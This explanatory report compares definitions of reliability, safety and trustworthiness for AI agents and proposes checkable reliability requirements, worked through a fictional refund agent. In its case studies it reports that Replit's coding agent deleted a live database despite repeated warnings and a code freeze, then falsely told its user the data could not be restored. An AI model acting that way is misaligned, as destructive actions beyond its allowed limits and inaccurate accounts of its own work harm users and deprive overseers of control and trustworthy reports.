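# Reliable, Safe and Trustworthy AI: Defining and Checking Three Separate Criteria

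## What reliable, safe and trustworthy mean

Reliability, safety and trustworthiness are three criteria by which engineers, buyers and regulators judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The words often appear together, as in the title of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's framework for human-centred AI. In engineering each has its own definition, though in advertising they are little more than praise. A reliable system consistently behaves as intended. A safe system keeps harm within tolerable bounds. A trustworthy system meets the expectations of the people it affects, in a way that somebody can check. Evidence that a system meets one criterion may not show whether it meets the other two.

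In this fictional example, an online shop receives 20,000 refund requests a month and gives them to an AI agent. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) describes an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. The refund agent's environment consists of customers' messages and the shop's order records. The agent has one software tool for looking up orders and another for sending money to customers, and it can also pass a request to a member of staff. The payment tool matters most here. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead a customer, but this agent can also pay out the shop's money. At this volume, an error on one request in a thousand means twenty wrong decisions a month.

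### Three definitions

ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", a definition reproduced in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, which compares terms across AI standards. "Consistent" means that the same task under the same conditions has the same outcome, so an agent that pays a claim on Monday and turns down an identical one on Tuesday is not reliable. "Intended" means that the outcome is the one the shop wanted, so an agent that turns down every valid claim is not reliable either, even though it is consistent.

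This definition can't be tested because it specifies no conditions or period. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, defines reliability more fully as an item's ability to perform as required for a set time under set conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) accept a reliability claim only when someone has defined what counts as a failure, specified the users, inputs and tools that the claim covers, and documented the evidence. The working definition of reliability is therefore consistent intended behaviour and results under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. For the refund agent, the conditions might be messages in English about orders from the past 90 days, and the number of uses might be 20,000, which is one month's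 requests.

An older definition of safety comes from outside AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide is usually cited as Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A safe product therefore still carries some risk, but the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from every hazard. The guide recommends using a plainer adjective where possible, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

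What is tolerable depends on the context, on society's current values, and on what is achievable and at what cost, so the threshold is a choice. Two shops could run the same agent, suffer the same losses and reach opposite verdicts on its safety without either miscalculating, which is a good reason to require each to write down its threshold.

Guide 51 defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. A refund agent is unlikely to injure anyone. Its main hazards are mistaken payments, refunds that customers were owed but didn't receive, and leaks of customers' data. Assessing its safety therefore requires a broader definition, such as the one in Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which includes losses of money and information.

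ISO/IEC 22989 also defines trustworthiness, as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The refund agent's stakeholders have different expectations. Customers want their money, the owner wants no fraud, and the staff want a queue they can manage. A note in the SC 42 matrix lists reliability and safety among the characteristics of trustworthiness, alongside others such as security and privacy, and says that which of them apply depends on the context. The definition is distinctive in requiring verifiability, which includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence, according to a note in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a separate vocabulary. Calling the refund agent trustworthy therefore requires evidence that it meets expectations, as well as satisfied customers.

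Anyone who copies these definitions into a contract should name the edition. The edition of *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026) from SIST, the Slovenian standards institute, contains a corrected text of December 2025. ISO/IEC's draft amendment (2025) on generative AI is listed for publication in March 2027.

### Why reliability is no proxy for safety

Making a system more reliable does not necessarily make it safe, according to Leveson, who has worked on software and safety since computers first began to control dangerous equipment. She considers the contrary assumption, that nothing goes wrong if nothing fails, one of the most pervasive in engineering.

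Her argument depends on defining a failure as a component not doing what its requirements specify. If the requirements lead to a loss, the component can satisfy them and the loss still follows. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in this way. Its landing legs generated spurious signals when they deployed during the descent, as expected. The onboard software treated those signals as a sign of touchdown, as specified, and shut down the descent engines. Neither the legs nor the software failed, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

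The refund agent can lose money in the same way. Suppose the shop's specification requires it to refund any order with the status "returned". The warehouse system sets that status whenever the courier scans a parcel back in at the depot, even if the courier just couldn't deliver it at the first attempt and will take it out again the next morning. A customer who had written in about the delay then gets both the refund and the goods. The agent makes this harmful error every time because it follows its specification.

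If 2 per cent of requests concern such parcels, the agent makes 400 wrong payments a month, and at $40 an order the shop loses $16,000. A consistency test would not reveal any of this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the consistency of outcomes by running each test task several times, taking the share p of runs that succeed, and scoring the task

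(2p − 1)²

before averaging over all tasks. The score is 1 if every run succeeds, 0 if half of them do, and 1 again if every run fails. Judged against its written specification, the refund agent succeeds on every request. Judged against what the shop really wanted, it fails on the same 2 per cent every time. Its consistency is a perfect 1 either way. A different agent that went wrong at random, on 2 per cent of the runs of every task, would make just as many errors and score (2 × 0.98 − 1)², or about 0.92. The formula is not at fault, since Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure consistency separately from accuracy. But a buyer who took the higher score for a sign of greater safety would be mistaken.

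Whether the agent with the perfect score is reliable depends on what "intended" means. If it covers only what the shop wrote in the specification, the agent is reliable but unsafe. If it also covers the shop's unwritten wish not to pay twice, the agent is consistent but neither reliable nor safe.

One way to close this gap is to write the missing rule into the requirements, so that a double payment counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues go some way towards this by calling for failure definitions that cover unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as well as wrong outcomes. This is sensible and brings the two criteria closer together, but it works only for hazards that somebody has already thought of. Leveson separates a system's requirements, which come from its mission, from the constraints on acceptable ways of carrying out that mission. A chemical plant can reliably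 produce chemicals while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. Its mission is production, and keeping the neighbours unharmed is a constraint. Similarly, the refund agent's mission is to settle requests, and paying nobody twice is a constraint. To find the constraints, someone has to work backwards from the possible losses, not just count how often the agent completes its task.

Safety also depends on the surroundings in a way that reliability may not. Leveson illustrates this with a gun in a 2020 column in *Communications of the ACM*. A gun fired in an empty desert, pointing away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe. In a crowded mall, the same gun is just as reliable but no longer safe. Similarly, if a shop raises the largest refund its agent may issue from $50 to $5,000, the agent may err no more often than before, but each error can now cost a hundred times as much.

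A system can also be safe but unreliable. An agent that passed all 20,000 requests to the staff without acting on any would never pay the wrong person. But it would be useless, because the staff would still have to handle every request, which at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a month. If the agent instead told every customer that no refund was due, it would do a lot of harm, because the shop owes many of them money. Leveson makes the same point about nuclear bombs, where the surest protection against accidental detonation is not to build one.

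Pan and colleagues count refusing a case, or escalating it to a person, as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support. The all-refusing agent is unreliable because it also hands over the easy cases, which the shop bought it to handle. When an agent hands over only some cases, safety and reliability can conflict, because a stricter rule for handing cases over prevents some wrong payments but leaves more of the job undone. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Her examples are enough to establish this, since the claim requires only one system that is safe but unreliable and one that is reliable but unsafe. They do not show how often systems have one property without the other, and in many simple machines the two probably go together most of the time.

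### Good behaviour without evidence, and trust without grounds

In another version of the example, the shop has corrected the rule about returned parcels, and the agent decides every request properly for a year. Nobody tested the agent before launch, the system deletes its conversations each night, and the owner sees only a monthly total of money paid out. The agent is reliable and safe, but it is not trustworthy in the ISO/IEC sense because nobody can establish that it met the customers' expectations. If a customer complains of an unfair refusal, the shop cannot show that the refusal was justified.

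Under the standard, an agent is trustworthy only if someone has checked it, whereas in ordinary English an honest person is arguably trustworthy whether or not anyone has checked. The stricter meaning makes sense for a purchaser, who cannot distinguish an agent that behaves well in secret from one that behaves badly in secret. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) similarly argues that a rational person or organisation depends on a system only with evidence that its benefits far outweigh its risks.

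The reverse case is an agent that people trust without grounds. The SC 42 matrix, quoting an earlier report on AI, defines trust as a stakeholder's degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended. Because trust describes the people and not the system, it can rise while the system stays the same or gets worse. Suppose the refund agent writes courteous, fluent messages, and a clerk checks its first forty decisions, finds nothing wrong and stops checking. Forty decisions are 0.2 per cent of one month's requests, and if they all came from one quiet day, they may include no late parcels, damaged goods or attempted fraud.

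Professionals make this mistake too. Pan and colleagues recount that a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government cited nonexistent works and included a fabricated court quotation, both apparently generated by AI. Somebody let them through, although a search for the references would have exposed them. Groundless trust can turn out well if the agent happens to be good, but the clerk's confidence is not evidence that it is. A satisfaction survey among the staff would measure only that confidence.

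### Tests, records and explanations

Three kinds of support help to establish the criteria: tests, records and explanations. Each comes with terms of its own.

Tests contribute to verification and validation, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Verification confirms by objective evidence that a system meets its written specification, while validation confirms by the same sort of evidence that it meets the needs of its intended use. According to the notes in the SC 42 matrix, verification shows that "the system was built right" and validation that "the right system was built". The agent that refunded every "returned" order would have passed verification, but validation against real deliveries, including parcels that come back to the depot and go out again, might have caught the error.

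Leveson writes in her column that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that testing can show only that the software agrees with its requirements. She bases this on the hundreds of accident reports she has read, and it is credible for conventional programs. The generalisation applies less well to AI agents, because they can also violate sound requirements. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Checking only whether the requirements are safe would miss failures like this, so such agents also need verification that they follow their requirements.

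Records are most useful as an audit trail, which lists events and decisions in time order and lets a reader detect later changes. Chat logs that any administrator can edit without detection are not an audit trail. Ojewale (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, adds that the trail should link technical events, such as the deployment of a new model, with the approvals and waivers behind them, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. For the refund agent, the trail would include an entry for each payment and one for the manager who approved the current refund limit.

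NIST distinguishes three terms used in explaining an AI system. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. Suppose the agent pays a customer $40 for a broken lamp. Transparency would show that it read the order, examined the customer's photograph and issued $40 at 10:42. Explainability would show which factors counted and how they combined, here the visible damage and a delivery date inside the refund period. Interpretability would show that the shop returns money for goods that arrive broken and that the customer doesn't need to do anything more.

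ISO/IEC defines these terms differently from NIST. The SC 42 matrix defines transparency as making appropriate information about a system available to those concerned, and explainability as the system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in terms people can understand. It links explainability to the question "Why?", so the ISO/IEC term covers much of what NIST splits between "how" and "why". This report uses the broader ISO/IEC sense. A note to the definition adds that an explanation need not argue that the decision was the best one, so a clear account of a wrong payment is still a good explanation if it reports what actually produced the payment.

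| Support | For reliability | For safety | For trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Measure how often the agent gives the intended result under the stated conditions | Try to push the agent past its limits, for example into paying twice | Give outsiders a result they can repeat |
| Records | Count failures and requests after launch | Let staff trace a wrong payment and stop the next one | Let an auditor reconstruct decisions and approvals |
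| Explanations | Help engineers find the cause of a recurring error | Help a reviewer spot a bad reason before the money leaves | Give a customer grounds to accept or contest a decision |

All of this evidence comes from one configuration of the system. When a prompt, policy, model or tool changes, Pan and colleagues advise documenting the change and retesting whatever it affects, because the earlier results may no longer hold. For example, if a shop replaces the model inside its refund agent, last month's test results describe the old agent, even if the name on the chat window stays the same.

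## How the leading definitions relate the three criteria

People who accept the same definitions of reliability, safety and trustworthiness can still disagree about how the three are related. One framework assigns them to different groups of people. Others treat reliability and safety as parts of trustworthiness, and some reliability engineers treat safety as part of reliability. Although much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, each scheme also gives the people who adopt it a different list of things to do.

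### Levels of responsibility

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman links reliability to a team's technical practices, safety to how managers run an organisation, and trustworthiness to independent oversight. He writes "trustworthy" instead of "trusted" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it. His *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (October 2020) lists fifteen practices, five at each of these three levels.

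The team's practices are audit trails, software engineering workflows, verification and validation testing, bias testing, and explainable user interfaces. For the refund agent, the engineers would record who changed what and when, follow a set procedure for collecting and cleaning data, and test the agent with typical customers. They would also check that the data do not lead it to treat some customers worse than others. An explainable interface would give a customer the reason for a refusal and a way to challenge it. Research Features describes this purpose in an account of Shneiderman's work.

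The organisation's practices are leadership commitment to safety, hiring and training with safety in mind, extensive reporting of failures and near misses, internal review boards, and alignment with industry standards. All five practices depend on the shop's managers. If a clerk stops a $4,000 payment to the wrong customer just before it goes out, the shop loses nothing, and the review board will hear of it only if staff report near misses. A manager who pays staff by the number of requests they close will probably get few such reports.

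The industry-level list consists of government regulation, external audits by accounting firms, insurers that compensate for failures, civil society organisations, and professional bodies and research institutes. A shop can buy insurance or hire an auditor, but it can't set up a regulator. Independence doesn't guarantee careful work either. Shneiderman's February paper names Deloitte among the accounting firms with demonstrated value in auditing, but Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report with invented references.

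Audit trails, validation testing and explainable interfaces all come under reliability, although safety reviewers and outside auditors need them too. The list makes more sense as a division of labour than as a classification of evidence, because engineers have to build an audit trail whoever reads it later. A company that used the list to classify evidence might let its engineers alone decide what to log. They would probably choose errors and response times, and an auditor might then find no record of who approved the $50 refund limit.

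The list can't be used to judge the agent itself. A team can follow all five practices and still release an agent that pays the wrong people, since none of them includes a failure rate. The full set of fifteen recommendations wouldn't work as a pass mark either because, according to Research Features, no industry is likely to implement all of them and each still needs research and testing to validate it.

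### Trustworthiness as the umbrella

In the ISO/IEC standard, trustworthiness includes reliability and safety among many other characteristics. A note in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's matrix lists twelve: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. These are only examples, so the shop must write down what its customers, owner and staff expect, choose the characteristics that cover those expectations, and verify each one. Customers who want their money need a reliable agent; the owner, who worries about fraud, needs security and safety; and the staff mostly need usability and availability.

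An open list of characteristics can suit both a hospital and a shop, but it also lets a vendor leave out any on which its product performs badly. For example, a vendor could omit privacy and still call the refund agent trustworthy for its context. Buyers should therefore ask which characteristics the vendor left out and why.

Besides the Guide 51 definition of safety, the matrix contains one from a technical report on testing AI systems, which defines safety as the expectation that, under defined conditions, a system does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Only the Guide 51 definition mentions tolerance. Suppose the refund agent makes one wrong payment of $40 a month. A shop that tolerates this loss can call the agent safe under Guide 51, but someone who reads the other definition strictly could call it unsafe, because it puts the shop's property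 at risk in normal use. A contract that refers only to "the ISO definition of safety" is therefore ambiguous.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also treats trustworthiness as the overall category, but breaks it down in more detail, into seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check.

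NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base because it is a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the rest because it relates to all of them. A shop with an AI refund agent would sensibly start at the base and check that the agent can tell a return from a complaint, since there is little point in examining its fairness if it can't. The shop would then name someone accountable for each of the other characteristics and decide what information to give the people affected.

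NIST warns that dealing with the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because they usually involve trade-offs. If the shop kept customers' photographs for a year, it could explain old decisions better, but a leak would expose more people. NIST's own examples include privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST does not settle such conflicts. Their resolution depends on the values at stake, and NIST expects organisations to resolve them openly and justify the result. It also considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so a high average across them is not enough.

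According to RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for people who run AI risk programmes, the White House ordered the framework's current revision, which removes certain language but keeps the four core functions, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST had not published version 1.1 by March 2026, and its web page shows the 2023 text with a notice that a revision is in progress. As with the ISO/IEC definitions, a contract should name the version, here 1.0.

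### Safety as part of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions. Besides consistency, these are robustness, which is steady performance when inputs or tools vary; predictability, which is confidence that matches results; and safety. They take the four from practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, where engineers judge failures by their consequences as well as their frequency. By "safety" they mean only that harm stays bounded when the agent fails. Their safety score is

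1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

where a violation is a breach of a constraint that somebody fixed in advance, and severity runs from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. They then leave this score out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions.

The refund agent shows why safety is reported separately from the overall score. Suppose it scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, and in 1 per cent of requests it sends money to the wrong person, a violation of the highest severity. That is 200 payments a month. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The overall score without safety is 0.80, and including safety as a fourth dimension would raise it to about 0.85, despite the 200 serious violations a month. Reporting safety separately does not quite solve the problem, because 0.99 still looks excellent. Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration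 in safety as a hard constraint. For the shop, the clearest version would be a limit on the number of wrong payments.

Leveson argues that neither reliability nor safety implies the other, which counts against treating safety as part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues partly answer this kind of objection. They call their scheme a working operationalisation, not a redefinition, and they acknowledge an older engineering tradition in which reliability and safety are separate attributes of "dependability". That tradition also includes availability and maintainability, which they exclude because these depend more on the infrastructure than on the agent's behaviour. They avoid the term "trustworthiness" because it would bring in fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

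Their safety score counts harm only when the agent breaks a predefined constraint. In their customer service tests, the constraint on financial accuracy forbids refunding more than the customer paid. If an agent fully refunds a parcel that the courier then delivers, the customer has both the parcel and the money, but the agent has broken no constraint and its score stays at 1. Working backwards from the possible losses, as Leveson recommends, would give a better chance of noticing that a constraint was missing. So whether anyone looks for hazards outside the existing rules matters more than whether safety is a dimension of reliability.

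Pan and colleagues widen reliability further by adding recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability concerns whether staff can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and how long this takes. This is useful for the refund agent because a payment that the bank can recall within the hour is a much smaller problem than one that it can't. Governability concerns whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time, and whether they can meet obligations to delete data. ISO/IEC would put much of this under accountability and privacy. With both additions, "reliability" covers nearly as much as "trustworthiness" does in other definitions, so a vendor who promises reliability may mean far more or far less than the buyer supposes.

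### Two failures under each scheme

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline would not pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything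 on its website.

The other failure happened in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records, and the agent kept changing code during a freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he restored it himself, and The Stack, a technology news site, found the rollback feature described in Replit's quick-start documentation. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it attributed the deletion to panic, but that explanation is not evidence of the real cause.

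Rabanser and colleagues themselves classify both failures, and Pan and colleagues classify the chatbot's failure. The other entries in the table come from applying each scheme's wording.

| Scheme | Air Canada's chatbot | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | Team: nobody validated the answers against the fare rules | Team: development work and live data shared one database |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Reliability, quality, accountability | Integrity, safety, reliability |
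| NIST | Valid and reliable; accountable and transparent | Safe; secure and resilient |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Predictability | Safety, robustness |
| Pan and colleagues | Technical component failure | Unauthorised action; poor governability |

The definitions label the chatbot's failure differently, but under any of them the main remedy was for Air Canada to compare the chatbot's answers with its fare rules. Rabanser and colleagues, who treat the failure as one of predictability, also infer that tests of the chatbot's confidence would have exposed the problem. They point out that it gave wrong information with high apparent confidence, showed no sign of uncertainty and could not defer to an authoritative source. Their inference goes beyond the evidence, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and one screenshot can't show how well the chatbot's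 confidence matched its accuracy. If the chatbot was just displaying a stored paragraph, it had no confidence to measure, and the remedy was to correct the paragraph. Pan and colleagues diagnose a failure of provenance and service reliability, which fits whether or not the text was stored.

The umbrella schemes also cover what Air Canada did afterwards. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides did not settle. A more accurate chatbot would help later customers, but Moffatt needed the company to accept responsibility for the old one. None of Rabanser and colleagues' four dimensions covers that, which is reasonable for a scheme that measures agents but would be a serious gap in one used to judge an airline.

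In the Replit case, how the failure is classified does change the remedy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a robustness test, in which testers rephrase the order not to delete the database and check whether the agent still follows it. A developer who saw only a robustness failure would try to make the agent follow orders more consistently, while one who saw a safety failure, or a flaw in the engineering workflow, would remove the agent's access to live data.

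SaaStr reported that Replit separated development databases from production ones and restricted the agent to development by default. According to Replit's documentation, changes in the editor do not directly modify live data once an app is published. To address the false statement about recovery, Replit introduced one-click restoration and gave the agent access to its internal documentation. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze. The lack of an enforced freeze had been one of SaaStr's main complaints.

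The same choice arises with the refund agent's $50 limit. Suppose 200 of the month's 20,000 requests are for more than $50. If the limit is only an instruction, and the agent ignores it in 2 per cent of those cases, it makes four payments over the limit each month. Training that cut this failure rate to a tenth would still leave about five a year. A payment tool that rejects any amount above $50 would prevent them all, however the customer phrases the request, provided the tool works. But it would not stop wrong payments of $40, and to prevent those the shop needs an agent that makes better decisions.

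### Whether to keep the criteria separate

The best reason for keeping safety and reliability separate is that they need different evidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists them as two of the five dimensions of trustworthiness. Evidence for safety includes, for example, hazard analysis, monitors that run during use, and fallback policies. For reliability, which the paper groups with robustness, it calls for stress tests, boundary-case tests and analysis of how failures arise. The Replit case supports the distinction. SaaStr would not have learned from a long run of successful coding sessions that the agent could reach live data, but a hazard analysis that began with the loss of the database would have led directly to asking who could delete it.

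Meeting the three criteria also takes different people. An engineer can make the refund agent less sensitive to phrasing, but the owner has to decide how much loss is tolerable, and neither is well placed to certify the result to customers. Shneiderman's levels help separate these roles, even for someone who disagrees with where he places particular practices.

However, the criteria overlap. For example, a payment to the wrong person is both an unreliable result and a harm. Al-Refai and colleagues do not treat their dimensions as "independent checkboxes". Their reliability dimension requires evidence that local errors do not escalate into failures of the whole system, which many engineers would call a safety matter.

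When the criteria overlap, a scorecard can count some properties twice without anyone noticing. Suppose a buyer gives reliability, safety and trustworthiness a third of the marks each, and calculates the trustworthiness mark, ISO-style, as the average of reliability, safety, privacy and transparency. Reliability and safety then each carry 1/3 + 1/12 of the total, or about 42 per cent, while privacy and transparency carry about 8 per cent each. Reliability and safety together make up five-sixths of the score, although the buyer meant to give trustworthiness equal weight.

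This is a good reason not to add the criteria up, but the shop can still use all three. It can record each wrong payment once and attach both labels, so that engineers count it as a failure and managers total the money involved. It can set a minimum for each criterion instead of averaging them, in keeping with NIST's remark about the weakest characteristics. It can also limit the trustworthiness assessment to what the other two leave out, namely whether outsiders can verify the claims and whether the agent meets further expectations such as privacy.

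Another objection is that dividing responsibility leaves gaps. SaaStr had never imagined that its preview and development work used the same database as its live app, but Replit had built its product that way. Apparently each left the other to separate the data. Research Features notes that complete AI systems combine products and services from many suppliers, any of which may change from one day to the next, so such gaps are probably common. Merging the criteria into one called "trustworthiness" would not close them, because SaaStr and Replit would still have to settle who controls access to the data. Naming an owner for each safeguard, including those a supplier runs, would help more.

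On balance, the case for separating the criteria is stronger. A careful buyer can correct double counting. But an organization that folds safety into a general score may never do the hazard analysis, and no one could tell from the score that it was missing.

### Choosing a scheme

The choice of definition should depend on the decision it will inform. Shneiderman's levels suit a manager dividing up work. ISO/IEC's umbrella definition suits a buyer writing a contract, as long as the contract lists the characteristics it covers and says which definition of safety applies. NIST's framework is better for weighing competing aims, such as privacy and explanation, across a whole system. Engineers comparing two versions of an agent can use Rabanser and colleagues' dimensions, leaving safety out of the average, and should add recoverability if the agent can move money or delete data. Many organisations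 will need more than one scheme, and these should write down one definition of "safety" and use it throughout.

When two schemes label the same failure differently, the disagreement can wait if both labels lead to the same remedy. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the remedy that still works when the agent disobeys. For the refund agent, that means building the $50 limit into the payment tool before trying to make the agent more obedient.

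## Writing and measuring a reliability requirement

A $50 limit in the payment tool caps the cost of each mistake, but the shop still has to decide what counts as a mistake and how many it will accept. A contract that requires a "reliable" agent doesn't settle either question. Requiring 99 per cent accuracy doesn't settle them either, because the supplier could choose easy test requests. A checkable requirement states what counts as a failure, the operating conditions, the period or number of uses, and the target.

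### From definition to requirement

According to Rabanser and colleagues, classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability of operating for a stated period, under stated conditions, without a failure. They think this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. Engineers have not agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent, nobody can list in advance every web page, tool and instruction an agent may encounter, and the conditions change along with software, data and users. These are good reasons for caution with a general assistant, but they apply less to the refund agent. It reads one kind of message and has two tools, so its owner can write most of the missing definitions in an afternoon.

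The classical form needs adjusting for volume. If the agent gets one request in a thousand wrong, its chance of handling a month's 20,000 requests without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 20,000, or about two in a billion. To have a 90 per cent chance of a month without failures, it could fail on only one request in 190,000. A more practical target is a maximum number of failures over a stated amount of use, called the exposure.

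Pan and colleagues mention miles, task-hours and tool calls as units of exposure, and the choice of unit can make a system look more reliable. If a refund request takes three tool calls on average, the same 100 failures a month are 0.5 per cent of requests but 0.17 per cent of calls. The shop should count requests, since those are what customers experience. A supplier's list of past incidents is not enough to calculate a failure rate unless it also states the exposure.

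The requirement in the table follows Pan and colleagues' three-part test, which covers failure definition, operating conditions and evidence. It also includes the number of uses and the target.

| Part | Requirement for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Failure | Paying an invalid claim, refusing a valid one or paying the wrong amount; paying before looking up the order, or opening another customer's record, even if the decision is right; taking longer than 15 minutes; passing an easy case to the staff |
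| Operating conditions | Messages in English, typing errors included, about orders from the past 90 days; refunds of up to $50; an order tool that fails on up to 1 per cent of lookups; named versions of the model, prompt, tools and refund policy |
| Number of uses | 20,000 consecutive requests |
| Target | At most 100 failures; at most 2,000 requests passed to the staff; the right outcome in all five runs for at least 99 per cent of test requests |
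| Evidence | Test results for the named versions, then monthly failure counts from live use |

The limit of 100 failures is based on staff capacity. If staff can investigate and correct five failures a day, they can handle 100 in a month of 20 working days. The target also takes into account that nobody reviews a refund before it is paid. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If a clerk approved every payment, the shop could tolerate more agent errors.

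The requirement limits how many requests the agent can pass to the staff because a handover counts as a failure only when the case is easy. Without the limit, an agent could meet the failure target by finding a plausible reason to hand over nearly everything. At five minutes each, 2,000 handovers a month would take the staff about 167 hours.

The definition of failure includes correct decisions reached in a forbidden way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered the booking reference. No harm follows, because the caller is the real account holder, but someone who had guessed the reference could have changed the booking in the same way. A test that checks only the result would miss this failure. τ-bench, a customer service benchmark they use, counts a task as solved if the final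 state of the database matches the expected one, so they have to check for broken rules separately.

Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. This rule is hard to enforce because the reasoning a model writes down may not be how it reached its conclusion, as they acknowledge. The shop's requirement therefore defines forbidden routes by the agent's actions, which appear in the log.

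*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises setting the minimum acceptable results before running any tests and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into a composite score. The advice on timing is right, because a company that has already seen 130 failures and wants to launch next week may well set the limit at 150 so that the system passes.

### Counting success over repeated runs

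The requirement asks for five runs of each test request because an agent may handle the same request differently each time. Researchers summarise repeated runs in several ways. At-least-one-of-k success, usually written pass@k, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k runs. All-of-k success, written pass^k, is the share that it solves every time. If the agent solves a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, the two values for that task are

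at least one of k: 1 − (1 − p)^k

all of k: p^k

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the probability of passing a given task. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

Two agents that are both 80 per cent accurate can differ greatly on these measures. Given ten tasks, a steady agent always solves the same eight and never the other two, while an erratic agent has a 0.8 probability of solving each task on any attempt.

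| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At least one of five | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2^5 = 0.9997 |
| All of five | 0.80 | 0.8^5 = 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 |

Either agent would make about 4,000 wrong decisions a month at the shop. The steady agent's mistakes would all fall on two kinds of request, perhaps damaged goods and partly returned orders. Once the engineers found the pattern, they could send those requests to the staff and let the agent handle the other 16,000 without error. They could not do this with the erratic agent, because its mistakes would not be confined to particular kinds of request.

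The shop also needs the all-of-five figure because a customer who is refused on an invalid claim can write again. If the erratic agent treats each message afresh, the chance that at least one of five attempts extracts a payment is 1 − 0.33, or 67 per cent. The shop could prevent this by storing its first decision on each order and sending any further claim on that order to the staff. At-least-one-of-five success suits work such as programming, where an automatic test can pick out the one good attempt, but it is a poor measure for an agent whose first answer can trigger a payment.

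All-of-k success has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the overall accuracy of 0.80 to the fifth power gives 0.33 for both agents, which is far too low for the steady one.

Five runs also make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, depending on how the results split, and some tasks will be unanimous by luck. The average score to expect from K runs is

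(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For the erratic agent this is 0.36 + 0.64/5, or about 0.49. With 20 runs it would be about 0.39, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. Multiplying the shortfall from 1 by K/(K − 1) removes the bias. Here the shortfall is 0.512, and 0.512 × 5/4 = 0.64, so the corrected score is 0.36.

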